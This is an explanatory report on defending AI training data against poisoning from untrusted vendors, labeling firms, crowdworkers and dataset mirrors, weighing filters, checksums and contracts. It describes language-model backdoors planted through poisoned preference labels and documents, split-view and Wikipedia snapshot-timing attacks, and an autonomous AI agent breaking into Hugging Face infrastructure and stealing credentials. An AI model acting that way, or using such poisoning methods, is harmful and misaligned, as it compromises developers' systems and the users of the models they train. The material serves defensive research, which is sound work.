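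Suppose two vendors each pick 10,000 pages at random from a billion. On average they would have 0.1 pages in common, so 50 shared pages would strongly suggest a common origin. Real vendors don't choose pages at random, and many honest collections will include widely copied texts such as software licenses, so shared obscure pages are better evidence. An attacker who controls a shared archive can reword the poisoned records for each buyer, which makes them harder to match.

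Without such a check, batches from one archive can look unusually trustworthy, because two copies of the same archive are at distance zero, closer than two independent honest batches are likely to be. The crude method for three vendors averages the two closest batches, so it would choose the two copies even if the archive were corrupted.

The NSA guidance has a similar weakness. It suggests trusting an image and its caption in web-crawled data only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This works if the sites obtained the pair independently, but if they all took it from one picture agency, the attacker only has to poison the agency.

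### One owner under several names

An attacker can also create extra vendors. With four honest vendors, an attacker who sells under one name controls 20% of the sources. Two names give it 33%, three give it 43% and four give it 50%, at which point the guarantees no longer hold. The attacker doesn't need more data, because it can split one delivery of 10,000 records into four of 2,500.

Counting records instead of vendors would remove the advantage of selling under extra names, but it would give large vendors more influence again. A data buyer has a better defense than a server that accepts anonymous accounts. The buyer signs a contract with each vendor, so it can ask who owns the company and refuse to buy from the same owner twice.

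One owner may legitimately use several names. Reach and USA Today Co, both in Tobitt's list, each publish many local newspapers. Whether a publisher's newspapers count as one source or many depends on the attack. A dishonest reporter affects one newspaper, while an intruder in a shared publishing system could alter all the newspapers that use it.

### When suppliers cooperate

Vendors with different owners can agree to submit the same false data. The theory already covers this because it treats all hostile sources as one adversary.

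Duddu and colleagues study a different kind of collusion, in which one adversary's attack makes another's more effective. Their framework covers cooperation between someone who poisons the training data and someone who later attacks the finished model. It also covers two attackers of a finished model, who might sell each other information or share the cost of querying it.

The first type matters more to a data buyer. A vendor could add records that make the model memorize more of its training data. An accomplice with access to the model could then test whether a particular person's record was in the training set, an attack called *membership inference*. The added records needn't introduce any false answers, so a filter for vendors with unusual error rates might not detect them.

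Contracts can deter collusion between vendors better than they can prevent a compromised archive from spreading poisoned data. Colluding vendors know what they are doing and risk losing their payment, whereas A, B and C in the earlier example were victims too.

### Paying vendors to be truthful

A buyer can also try to make dishonesty unprofitable. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, designed a payment scheme for this purpose. The buyer keeps a validation set secret and values a vendor's dataset D by how much it improves a model's prediction of that set T:

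log p(T | D) − log p(T).

This discourages vendors from padding their deliveries with copies. Suppose a vendor has three messages, all spam. The buyer's model initially treats every spam rate as equally likely, so it gives the next message a 1/2 probability of being spam. After the three records, it raises that probability to 4/5. If the vendor instead sends each message ten times, the model treats the copies as 30 independent records and raises the probability to 31/32.

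Let the secret set contain one message. The last column shows what the vendor can expect if it believes, based on its three real records, that this message is spam with probability 4/5.

| Delivery | Value if it is spam | Value if it isn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 records | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| Each record sent 10 times | 0.66 | −2.77 | −0.03 |

The copies make the model overconfident, and the penalty for a confident mistake outweighs the gain from a correct prediction. The set must stay secret, because a vendor who knew its contents could send only records that matched it.

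When there are several vendors, Sim and colleagues pay each one according to a weighted average of the value it adds to different groups of the others. The best-known average of this kind is the *Shapley value*. They prove that a vendor maximizes its expected payment by submitting its true data if it believes the others are doing the same.

The scheme pays less for data that other vendors also supply, but a vendor can get around this by selling under extra names. Suppose A and B sell the same archive, which is worth $90,000 to a buyer who removes duplicates. The Shapley value gives each of them $45,000. If A also sells the archive through a second company it registers, the three sellers receive $30,000 each and A's total rises to $60,000. Sim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no source can submit data under several identities.

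The proof also requires a Bayesian model, which computes probabilities directly from stated assumptions, and the paper leaves other kinds of model to future work. A bigger limitation for security is that the scheme influences only vendors who want to maximize their payment. Someone planting a backdoor may accept a little less money, and the backdoor might barely reduce the payment if its trigger never appears in the secret set.

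Paying less for redundant data also conflicts with defense by comparison, which needs several independent vendors of the same material. The lower price gives the second and third vendors less reason to enter the market.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

Official advice puts more weight on where data came from than on comparing batches. NIST treats data collection as part of the supply chain, alongside third-party software and models. It lists records of a dataset's origin, proof that nobody has altered the data, and access controls as ways to reduce the risk. It warns that poison in a large training corpus may be very difficult to detect. Data cleaning works better when a large share of the data is poisoned than against a stealthy attack.

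The guidance from the NSA and its partners is more specific about what a buyer should do:

- Record where data came from and every later change in a cryptographically signed log to which entries can only be added.
- Check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before bringing it in, and sign it digitally on arrival.
- Strongly consider requiring a formal certificate from the provider that its data contain no known compromised material.

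The word "known" weakens the certificate, because A, B and C could all have signed one in good faith while selling the poisoned archive. A list of each vendor's suppliers would have been more useful, since it would have shown the buyer that three of its seven vendors shared an origin. The guidance presents origin records mainly as a way to trace bad data, but a buyer can also use them before training to count its independent sources.

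The guidance also recommends adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, which looks doubtful for backdoors. In later experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents still installed a backdoor when the model trained on far more clean text.

### Many small licensors

The model fits much better when a developer licenses similar material from many small publishers. Suppose 2,000 local newspapers supply 5,000 articles each, and the developer wants to estimate the shares of ten topics. If 100 of the newspapers are hostile, the hostile fraction ε is 0.05. Jain and Orlitsky's filter needs about 1,300 sources and has an error of about 0.001, compared with up to about 0.05 for pooling. The filter's two figures ignore constant factors, and the constants in the proof would cancel its advantage here.

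A small batch from an honest source is also more likely to contain no bad records. If one record in 100,000 is bad and the bad records are scattered at random, a delivery of a million records contains ten bad ones on average, while 95% of the newspapers' batches contain none.

The table compares this case with five large vendors.

| Assumption | Five large vendors | 2,000 local newspapers |
|---|---|---|
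| 1. The source is known | The vendor is known, but its suppliers may not be | Yes, if the developer learns which paper each article came from |
| 2. Honest sources are similar and independent | Doubtful, since a developer often buys from vendors because they differ, and they may share suppliers | Similar, but papers may print the same agency stories |
| 3. Most sources are honest | Three compromised vendors are enough to break it | Plausible, unless a few owners control most papers |
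| 4. Honest batches are clean | Unlikely for very large deliveries | More plausible |
| 5. Average error is what matters | Not for backdoors | Not for backdoors |

Agency stories could undo much of the advantage. If 30% of every newspaper's articles come from one news agency, an attacker who controls the agency can corrupt up to 30% of every batch, and comparing newspapers won't reveal the corruption. The developer would have to separate the agency's articles and treat them as one more source.

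Buying from 2,000 publishers is also expensive. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EU's False Sense of Isolationism in AI and Copyright* (2025) argues that licensing may work for a few very large publishers but probably not for smaller ones. Contracts with millions of web publishers would cost too much to arrange, and collective licensing would only shift that problem to an intermediary.

Anyone who controls an intermediary can rewrite every batch that passes through it, even if the intermediary passes on the newspapers' names so that the developer can compare them. Each newspaper could make such changes detectable by digitally signing its articles before handing them over. The intermediary could still leave articles out, and the developer would need to get the keys for verifying the signatures from someone other than the intermediary.

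## Labeling firms and their workers

When a developer hires a labeling firm, the developer chooses the items and the firm only labels them. The firm can therefore corrupt the data only by returning wrong labels, which is *label-only corruption*. A firm that sorts messages into spam and not spam, for example, can't add copies of an investment offer or hide a trigger phrase in a document, as a vendor of finished data can.

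The developer can also send the same item to several firms and compare their answers, or mix in *known-answer items* that it has already carefully labeled. The known-answer items serve as trusted reference data, so semi-verified learning is possible even when most labelers are hostile.

Suppose honest firms get 2% of labels wrong and a hostile firm gets 10% wrong. A developer who includes 100 items with known answers and rejects any firm with six or more errors would reject an honest firm about 1.5% of the time and miss the hostile one about 6% of the time. With 500 items and a cutoff of 25 errors, both mistakes become rarer than 1 in 10,000. But the check fails if the firm can recognize the test items. Like any trusted reference data, the test items must cover the kinds of messages the firm deliberately mislabels.

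### Five firms and a shared set of messages

Suppose five firms, A to E, label 10,000 messages each, and 1,000 of the messages are the same for all five. Even with this overlap, the 50,000 labels cover 46,000 different messages. On the shared messages, A gets 20 wrong, B 15, C 10 and D 20, while E, which is hostile, gets 100 wrong. For simplicity, suppose no two firms mislabel the same message. The developer can't see these error counts, but it can count how often each pair of firms disagrees.

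| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 35 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| B | 35 | – | 25 | 35 | 115 |
| C | 30 | 25 | – | 30 | 110 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 30 | – | 120 |
| E | 120 | 115 | 110 | 120 | – |

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for reading such a table. A labeler is good if its error rate is at most τ and bad if it is at least 4τ. Two good labelers disagree on at most 2τ of items, while a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 3τ. The rule links two labelers if they disagree on less than 2.5τ of items and keeps the largest connected group. With τ = 2%, the cutoff is 50 messages, so the rule keeps A, B, C and D and drops E.

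If more than half of the labelers are good and the rest are bad, this method finds all the good ones and none of the bad ones with probability at least 1 − δ. Each labeler must label on the order of ln(N/δ)/τ items, where N is the number of labelers. Two honest firms that truly disagree on 4% of messages would exceed the cutoff by chance about once in 15 comparisons, but a chain of links through other firms can keep them both in the group.

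The pairwise filter for vendors would probably have kept E. If E's wrong labels are scattered at random, error rates measured on E's batch differ from those on the other batches by at most about 0.09, which is below the filter's cutoff of about 0.104 for five batches of 10,000. With shared messages, the developer can compare labels directly without training a classifier.

E could still escape detection by lying less. An error rate of 3% falls between good and bad, a range the theorem doesn't cover. If E mislabels only one type of offer, and five of the shared messages are of that type, it will contradict the other four firms on those five messages, fewer than the 20 on which honest firm A contradicts the other four.

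### Learning from a crowd

For their main results, Awasthi and colleagues assume a large pool of workers in which a share h always gives the right label and the others may answer in any way. They also assume that some rule in the hypothesis class labels every item correctly and that the developer can draw workers at random.

The obvious method is to take a majority vote on every item. If 70% of workers are perfect and the developer wants to be 95% sure that all of 100,000 labels are right, a standard bound requires about 180 votes per item. The method of Awasthi and colleagues needs only a constant number of votes per item on average, however large the dataset, and each worker labels just one item. To reach a final error of 1%, it works as follows.

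1. The learner collects many votes on a small set of items and trains a first classifier with an error of at most 5%.
2. On a larger set, it asks one random worker at a time and drops an item as soon as most of the answers match the first classifier's prediction. The items that remain are likely to be the classifier's mistakes.
3. It collects many votes on these and on some ordinary items, then trains a second classifier on a mixture in which half of the items are mistakes of the first.
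4. It trains a third classifier on items where the first two disagree. The final classifier is the majority vote of the three.

If each classifier has a 5% error on the kind of item it trained on, the vote's error is at most 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The saving comes from step 2, where an item that the first classifier got right needs at most 2.5 labels on average.

When perfect workers are a minority, the method needs known-answer items. If the workers are split on an item, the developer looks up the right answer and from then on uses only workers who get that item right. At h = 0.4, one such test is enough. In general, the method needs at most 2/h tests and, ignoring constant factors, about 1/h labels per item. For h = 0.1, that is at most 20 tests and about ten labels per item.

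A hostile firm that decides who labels what can undermine the random draw, because it can send every investment offer to the same few dishonest workers.

### Ratings when few raters are reliable

Few workers are perfect, and some tasks have no single right answer. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider workers who rate the quality of items on a scale from 0 to 1. A fraction h of the workers are reliable: they make independent errors, and their average ratings roughly match the manager's own ranking. The others may collude and know how the reliable workers behave. The manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items.

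Reliable workers approximately agree on which items are best, so they form one large cluster. Any two workers will probably have no rated items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it uses a semidefinite program to fill in the missing entries in the table of workers and items, favoring tables with only a few distinct row patterns. At most 1/h separate clusters can be as large as the reliable one, and the manager chooses among these clusters by personally rating a few items.

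When h is below 1/2, some trusted answers are necessary, as with any hostile majority. Without them, the adversary could copy the reliable raters' behavior with the items shuffled.

With probability at least 99%, the chosen items have an average quality within τ of the best possible selection. If half of the raters are reliable and the manager wants to select the best half of the items with τ = 0.1, the formulas give about 740 ratings by the manager and 160,000 by each worker, ignoring constant factors. Neither number grows with the number of items when there are as many workers as items. Asking each worker for 160,000 ratings is impractical, but Steinhardt and colleagues think this number can probably be reduced.

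The table compares these results, omitting constants except in the limit of 2/h.

| Result | Reliable labelers | Work per labeler | Trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, clear majority | 70% perfect, for example | 1 item | none |
| Awasthi and colleagues, any share | a share h perfect | 1/h items | at most 2/h |
| Awasthi and colleagues, no perfect labelers | more than half with error at most τ | ln(N/δ)/τ items | none |
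| Steinhardt and colleagues | a share h reliable on average | 1/(βh³τ⁴) ratings | log(1/(hβτ))/(βτ²) |

### Firm, subcontractor or worker

Labels often pass through several organizations. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer called Katya. She answered an advertisement from a company named Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor, a firm that sells training data. There she joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for a customer whom the managers called only "the client". Other workers then reviewed the results. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week.

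Each of these units can be the source, depending on the attack. Suppose 5 of a firm's 100 workers flip half of their labels and the rest make no mistakes. Only 2.5% of the firm's labels are wrong, so the firm would pass the comparison in the five-firm example. Comparing workers on shared items would expose all five. (By the earlier arithmetic, splitting a source into s parts helps when fewer than √s of them are bad, which is ten here.)

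Now suppose the firm instructs its workers to label investment offers "not spam". All 100 workers agree, so comparing their labels with each other won't reveal the problem, but comparing them with another firm's labels would. A developer therefore needs some of the same items labeled by different workers and by different firms. It also needs worker identities that the firm hasn't invented.

### When workers' answers aren't independent

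If five workers each mislabel 10% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.9% of items. If three of them instead paste answers from the same language model, which is wrong on 10% of items, the vote is also wrong on 10%. The three workers' matching answers would also look unusually trustworthy, as copies of one archive would.

The newest measurements of language model use come from surveys, not from professional labeling firms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged 83.7% of 49 respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as probable language model users, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. Some of the flags may be wrong, because the evidence was mainly copying and pasting, along with respondents'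 own admissions. Earlier estimates that they cite mostly lie between 20% and 46%.

The flagged answers were more alike than the human ones, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.35 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of respondents gave poor answers such as "yes" to open questions.

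In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had gathered written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen answers written by language models, and about a third of those 44 had noticed suspiciously similar answers from different workers.

One person may also work through several accounts. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk respondents shared closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. A shared office or internet provider could explain some of this, but so could one person using several accounts or a coordinated group.

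Labeling firms try to verify who is working. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software. Scale AI's Outlier platform uses identity checks and screen monitoring, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Five European privacy complaints challenge these practices, and Scale rejects the allegations.

### Poisoned preferences

Many labels for language models are preferences. A worker sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that get high rewards. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

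*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports an early experiment with a malicious worker who put a secret word into prompts and then preferred the harmful answers. Poisoning 0.5% of the data lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, about 5% of the data had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive the full training process. These workers wrote the prompts as well as the labels, so the attack corrupted both. A developer can block this version by having different people write the prompts and choose between the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote.

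Later results vary with how the attacker chooses the labels. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that the effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. *SAFER* (2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that flipping only 0.3% of preference labels can manipulate a model if the labels are carefully selected. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that flipping between 5% and 20% of selected harmlessness labels made a model steadily more harmful.

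Random errors do much less damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on randomly swapped labels. The average gap between the rewards for better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in quality, the reward models still worked fairly well, but swapping the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed the signal. This is a problem for known-answer checks, because a developer can write a known answer only for a fairly clear pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels typically have no true answer, since people may legitimately want different things.

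Removing unusual workers can change whose preferences count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful. Annotators may answer inconsistently because they are careless or because they find the question hard.

Asking workers to confirm their choices is also a weak safeguard. Wu showed 50 people the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials, and some explained why the rejected answer was better. If someone inside a firm later altered the choices, the workers might well approve the altered record.

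*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defense that doesn't need clean labels or worker identities. The paper studies a simple type of model in which flipping a pair's label changes its training gradient by a fixed amount, which the developer can calculate for every pair before training. If an attacker can flip at most K labels, the method discards the K pairs whose flips would have the largest effect.

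Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K = 100, and a flip changes the gradient by 1 for the 100 most influential pairs and by 0.2 for the others. Without a defense, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 0.01. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by only about 0.002. But trimming also discards honest information, and the simplest bound in the paper allows up to 0.012 for that loss. This brings the total bound to 0.014, and a bound computed this way is never lower than the undefended worst case. The actual loss may be much smaller if the remaining pairs are similar to the discarded ones. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on influential pairs.

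### Security and quality failures

In April 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune). Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. According to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

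This was an intrusion into the firm's own systems, not misconduct by some of its workers. The reports describe stolen data and don't mention altered labels. If intruders with similar access could also edit the database, they could change labels from any number of workers, and the developer would have to treat the whole firm as hostile.

A quality failure in September 2026 affected only part of a workforce. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts. In this case it is natural to treat each worker as a source, although contractors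 who used the same model may have made the same mistakes.

The Mercor breach also shows how one attack could compromise several labeling firms at once, as could happen to vendors that share an archive. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

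## Mirrored copies of datasets

A public dataset often exists in several places. Its publisher may offer it on a university website, and other people may upload copies to hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hugging Face is so large that *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) uses a sample of 554,300 datasets from it. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) found duplicates, missing metadata and a lack of persistent identifiers among medical image datasets on these platforms. A downloader may therefore be unable to tell which copy came first.

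Copies also end up inside other datasets. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gathered 565,000 3D medical scans from 253 public datasets, counting 782 datasets from one archive as a single dataset. Of the 253 datasets, 136 shared scans with at least one other, and chains of overlap linked 107 of them. The liver scan dataset LiTS, for example, is part of two larger collections, and a third collection later absorbed both.

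### What ten honest copies are worth

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 customers' messages contains 520 complaints, although the true share of complaints is 50%. An error of 0.02 is normal for a sample of this size, since the standard deviation is 0.016. Pooling ten independent datasets of this size would reduce the standard deviation to 0.005. Ten honest mirrors of the same dataset contain 5,200 complaints among 10,000 messages, so the estimate is still 0.52.

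Assumption 2 fails here even when every mirror is honest, because all the mirrors copy the same sample. Ten honest mirrors therefore provide no more statistical information than one.

On the other hand, tampering is much easier to spot. Honest mirrors don't vary by chance as honest vendors do, so a single altered record sets a mirror apart. The developer only has to find out which file the publisher released, rather than estimate anything from the comparison.

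### Checksums and majority votes

A *checksum* is a short number computed from a file. With a cryptographic method such as SHA-256, any change to the file gives a different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum. The publisher can *sign* the checksum with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

If a dataset has a signed checksum, the developer needs only one honest copy. Nine out of ten mirrors can be hostile, because the developer discards every file that doesn't match the checksum. As with signed newspaper articles, the developer has to get the public key from somewhere other than the mirror.

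Without a checksum, the developer can take the version that most mirrors hold. This works only if most of the mirrors copied the dataset separately and before the tampering.

Suppose there are five mirrors, A to E. D and E copied from the publisher, while A, B and C copied from an intermediate site, X. At some point an attacker changed 250 of the million records on X.

| When A, B and C copied from X | Mirrors with the original | Majority vote | Signed checksum |
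|---|---|---|---|
| All before the change | 5 of 5 | original | accepts all five |
| A before, B and C after | 3 of 5 | original | accepts A, D and E |
| All after the change | 2 of 5 | altered version | accepts D and E |

In the last row, the attacker wins the vote by changing one file. A developer who knew about X could count A, B and C as one source, as with vendors that share an archive, and the original would then win by two to one.

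Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of altering each exposed site, and makes the same changes wherever it succeeds. If all five mirrors copied separately from the publisher, the altered version wins the vote about once in 860 cases. If A, B and C all copied from X, and only X, D and E are exposed, the altered version wins once in 20. With the checksum, the developer is left without a usable file only if every copy is bad, which happens once in 3.2 million cases with separate mirrors and once in 8,000 with the shared source. Even then, the developer knows that something is wrong.

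A developer without a checksum can still look at where the mirrors disagree. In the last row of the table, they differ on only 250 records, few enough to read. The developer could also drop every disputed record, which removes all the altered ones as long as one mirror is honest. But a hostile mirror could then get any record dropped by altering it.

Scattered damage is even easier to repair. If each of five mirrors has a random 1% of its records altered, no two files match, but the developer can take the majority version of each record. Only about 10 records per million are altered in three or more mirrors. Within-source corruption defeats a comparison between vendors if it affects all of them, but it does little harm here unless the mirrors share the same bad records.

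### Datasets that are lists of links

Some publishers distribute an image dataset as a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for instance, lists about five billion images. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later, from whoever controls those addresses by then.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting attack *split-view poisoning*. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and put new images at the old addresses. The table gives some of the paper's measurements from 2022 and 2023. The last two columns are lower bounds.

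| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

For every dataset priced, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Newly released datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

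Carlini and colleagues counted downloads by buying six domains per dataset and logging the requests, without serving any images. They estimate that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. Controlling the images is enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture. A simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M took 1,000 captions containing a word such as "apple" and replaced all their images with one unrelated picture. It repeated this for ten words and trained a model on the result. The model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label that the attack was meant to produce. Each attack changed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The language-model backdoors also used a small absolute number of examples.

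Comparing downloads can reveal poisoning only if one of them was made before the attacker bought the domain. Everyone who fetches the images after that can receive the same poisoned version, in which case their copies will agree. Carlini and colleagues used older records to look for real attacks, searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC-3M they found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images.

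The proposed defense is for the publisher to record a checksum for every image when compiling the list. Six of the datasets now include SHA-256 checksums, among them CC-3M and LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no checksums, and LAION-400M's maintainers made theirs optional.

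They had a reason to do so. CC-3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original checksums. Website owners often resize and re-encode images, so a strict check would discard 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes. But developers usually train on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and a snapshot includes any malicious edit that hadn't been reverted when the article was copied.

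Carlini and colleagues found that the copying process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and make the edit just before. They estimate that such edits would get into the English snapshot for 6.5% of articles if Wikipedia didn't block the accounts involved. In other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They calculated these figures from past edits and made none of their own.

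The bad text is in the official file and every faithful mirror reproduces it, so a checksum can't help with this attack. Wikipedia could instead copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect roughly 90% of them if a bad edit survives for 2.5 hours on average. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. By then editors have reverted about 90% of malicious edits. An attacker who keeps restoring the text from new accounts would weaken the random ordering defense. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

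General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted version and no editors. An attacker may not need to own a page, since some pages let visitors post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* detected comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages in a recent crawl.

### Tampering on hosting platforms

There seems to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of someone altering a mirror of a well-known dataset. The closest incidents involve the platforms themselves or files that were malicious from the start.

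In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing server, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets, and has since closed the code paths involved and tightened admission controls. An intruder who could edit hosted files might also be able to edit the checksums on the host's page, so a signature from the publisher is safer.

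A download can change while its name stays the same. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models (not datasets) with 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a hidden program, but the instruction to run it arrived only in an update on November 26, so people who downloaded those models before and after that date got different files. A developer can detect such a change in a dataset by recording a checksum at the first download and comparing it with the checksum of the next one.

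Checksums don't protect against impostors, because an impostor's file matches the checksum its uploader provides. The developer also has to know whose signature to expect. Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, an unconfirmed first-person account, describes a dataset that imitated a popular one and contained 50 backdoored code samples among 1,050. The writer counted 2,400 downloads over six months. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could mislead AI research agents. The researchers posted under pseudonyms so that their real names wouldn't lead the agents to trust the data.

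### Where checksums stop helping

Re-encoded copies no longer match, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Perceptual hashes* can still match such copies. Kirchhoff and colleagues shrink each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and record whether each cell is brighter or darker than the median. Two scans count as duplicates if at most 100 of the 4,096 cells differ. In a manual check, 989 of 1,000 pairs within this limit were real duplicates, but so were 974 of 4,000 pairs above it.

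Perceptual hashing is good at finding copies but provides poor security, because an attacker can make any change too small to alter the hash. That probably includes adding the small patches that trigger many image backdoors. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers can design images to fool a perceptual hash.

Comparing copies is useful again here because re-encoding an image doesn't change its label. A developer can match the images with a perceptual hash and then check whether their labels are identical. As with unaltered copies, a majority is informative only if the mirrors copied the dataset separately.

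If the publisher signed a checksum for every record, a developer using a filtered copy can confirm that each remaining record is genuine, but not that the filter was fair. Someone who removes 1% of a million messages as "low quality" could remove all 3,000 Portuguese ones. To check this, the developer would have to rerun the filter on the original or compare the copy with others that used the same rule.

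An old copy can also match the checksum of a version that its publisher no longer endorses. LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, removing known links to suspected child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B. Mirrors of the original LAION-5B still match its checksums, so the developer also needs a current list of approved versions.

Finally, the original dataset may be bad. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working passwords and access keys in 6,003 public datasets, none of which a checksum would have detected. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a set of photographs used to train stroke detectors. Many of the people pictured had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that isn't caused by a stroke. Journals have retracted several papers that relied on flagged datasets,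 but at least two papers published this year used the stroke photographs.

To catch such errors, a developer has to compare datasets that different people collected. The theory of untrusted batches applies to these in its usual form, provided the collections are similar enough and really are separate draws. If two hospitals label Bell's palsy "not stroke" and the Kaggle set labels it "stroke", a pairwise filter could reject the Kaggle set. The filter might keep the Kaggle set if one of the hospitals had padded its own collection with the same photographs.

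Removing duplicates first reduces this risk. Kirchhoff and colleagues removed the duplicates they found, which cut their collection by 7.2%, to 524,250 scans. They found more than half of the duplicate pairs only after adapting their search method to particular datasets or tracing overlaps by hand, and they regard their count as a minimum.
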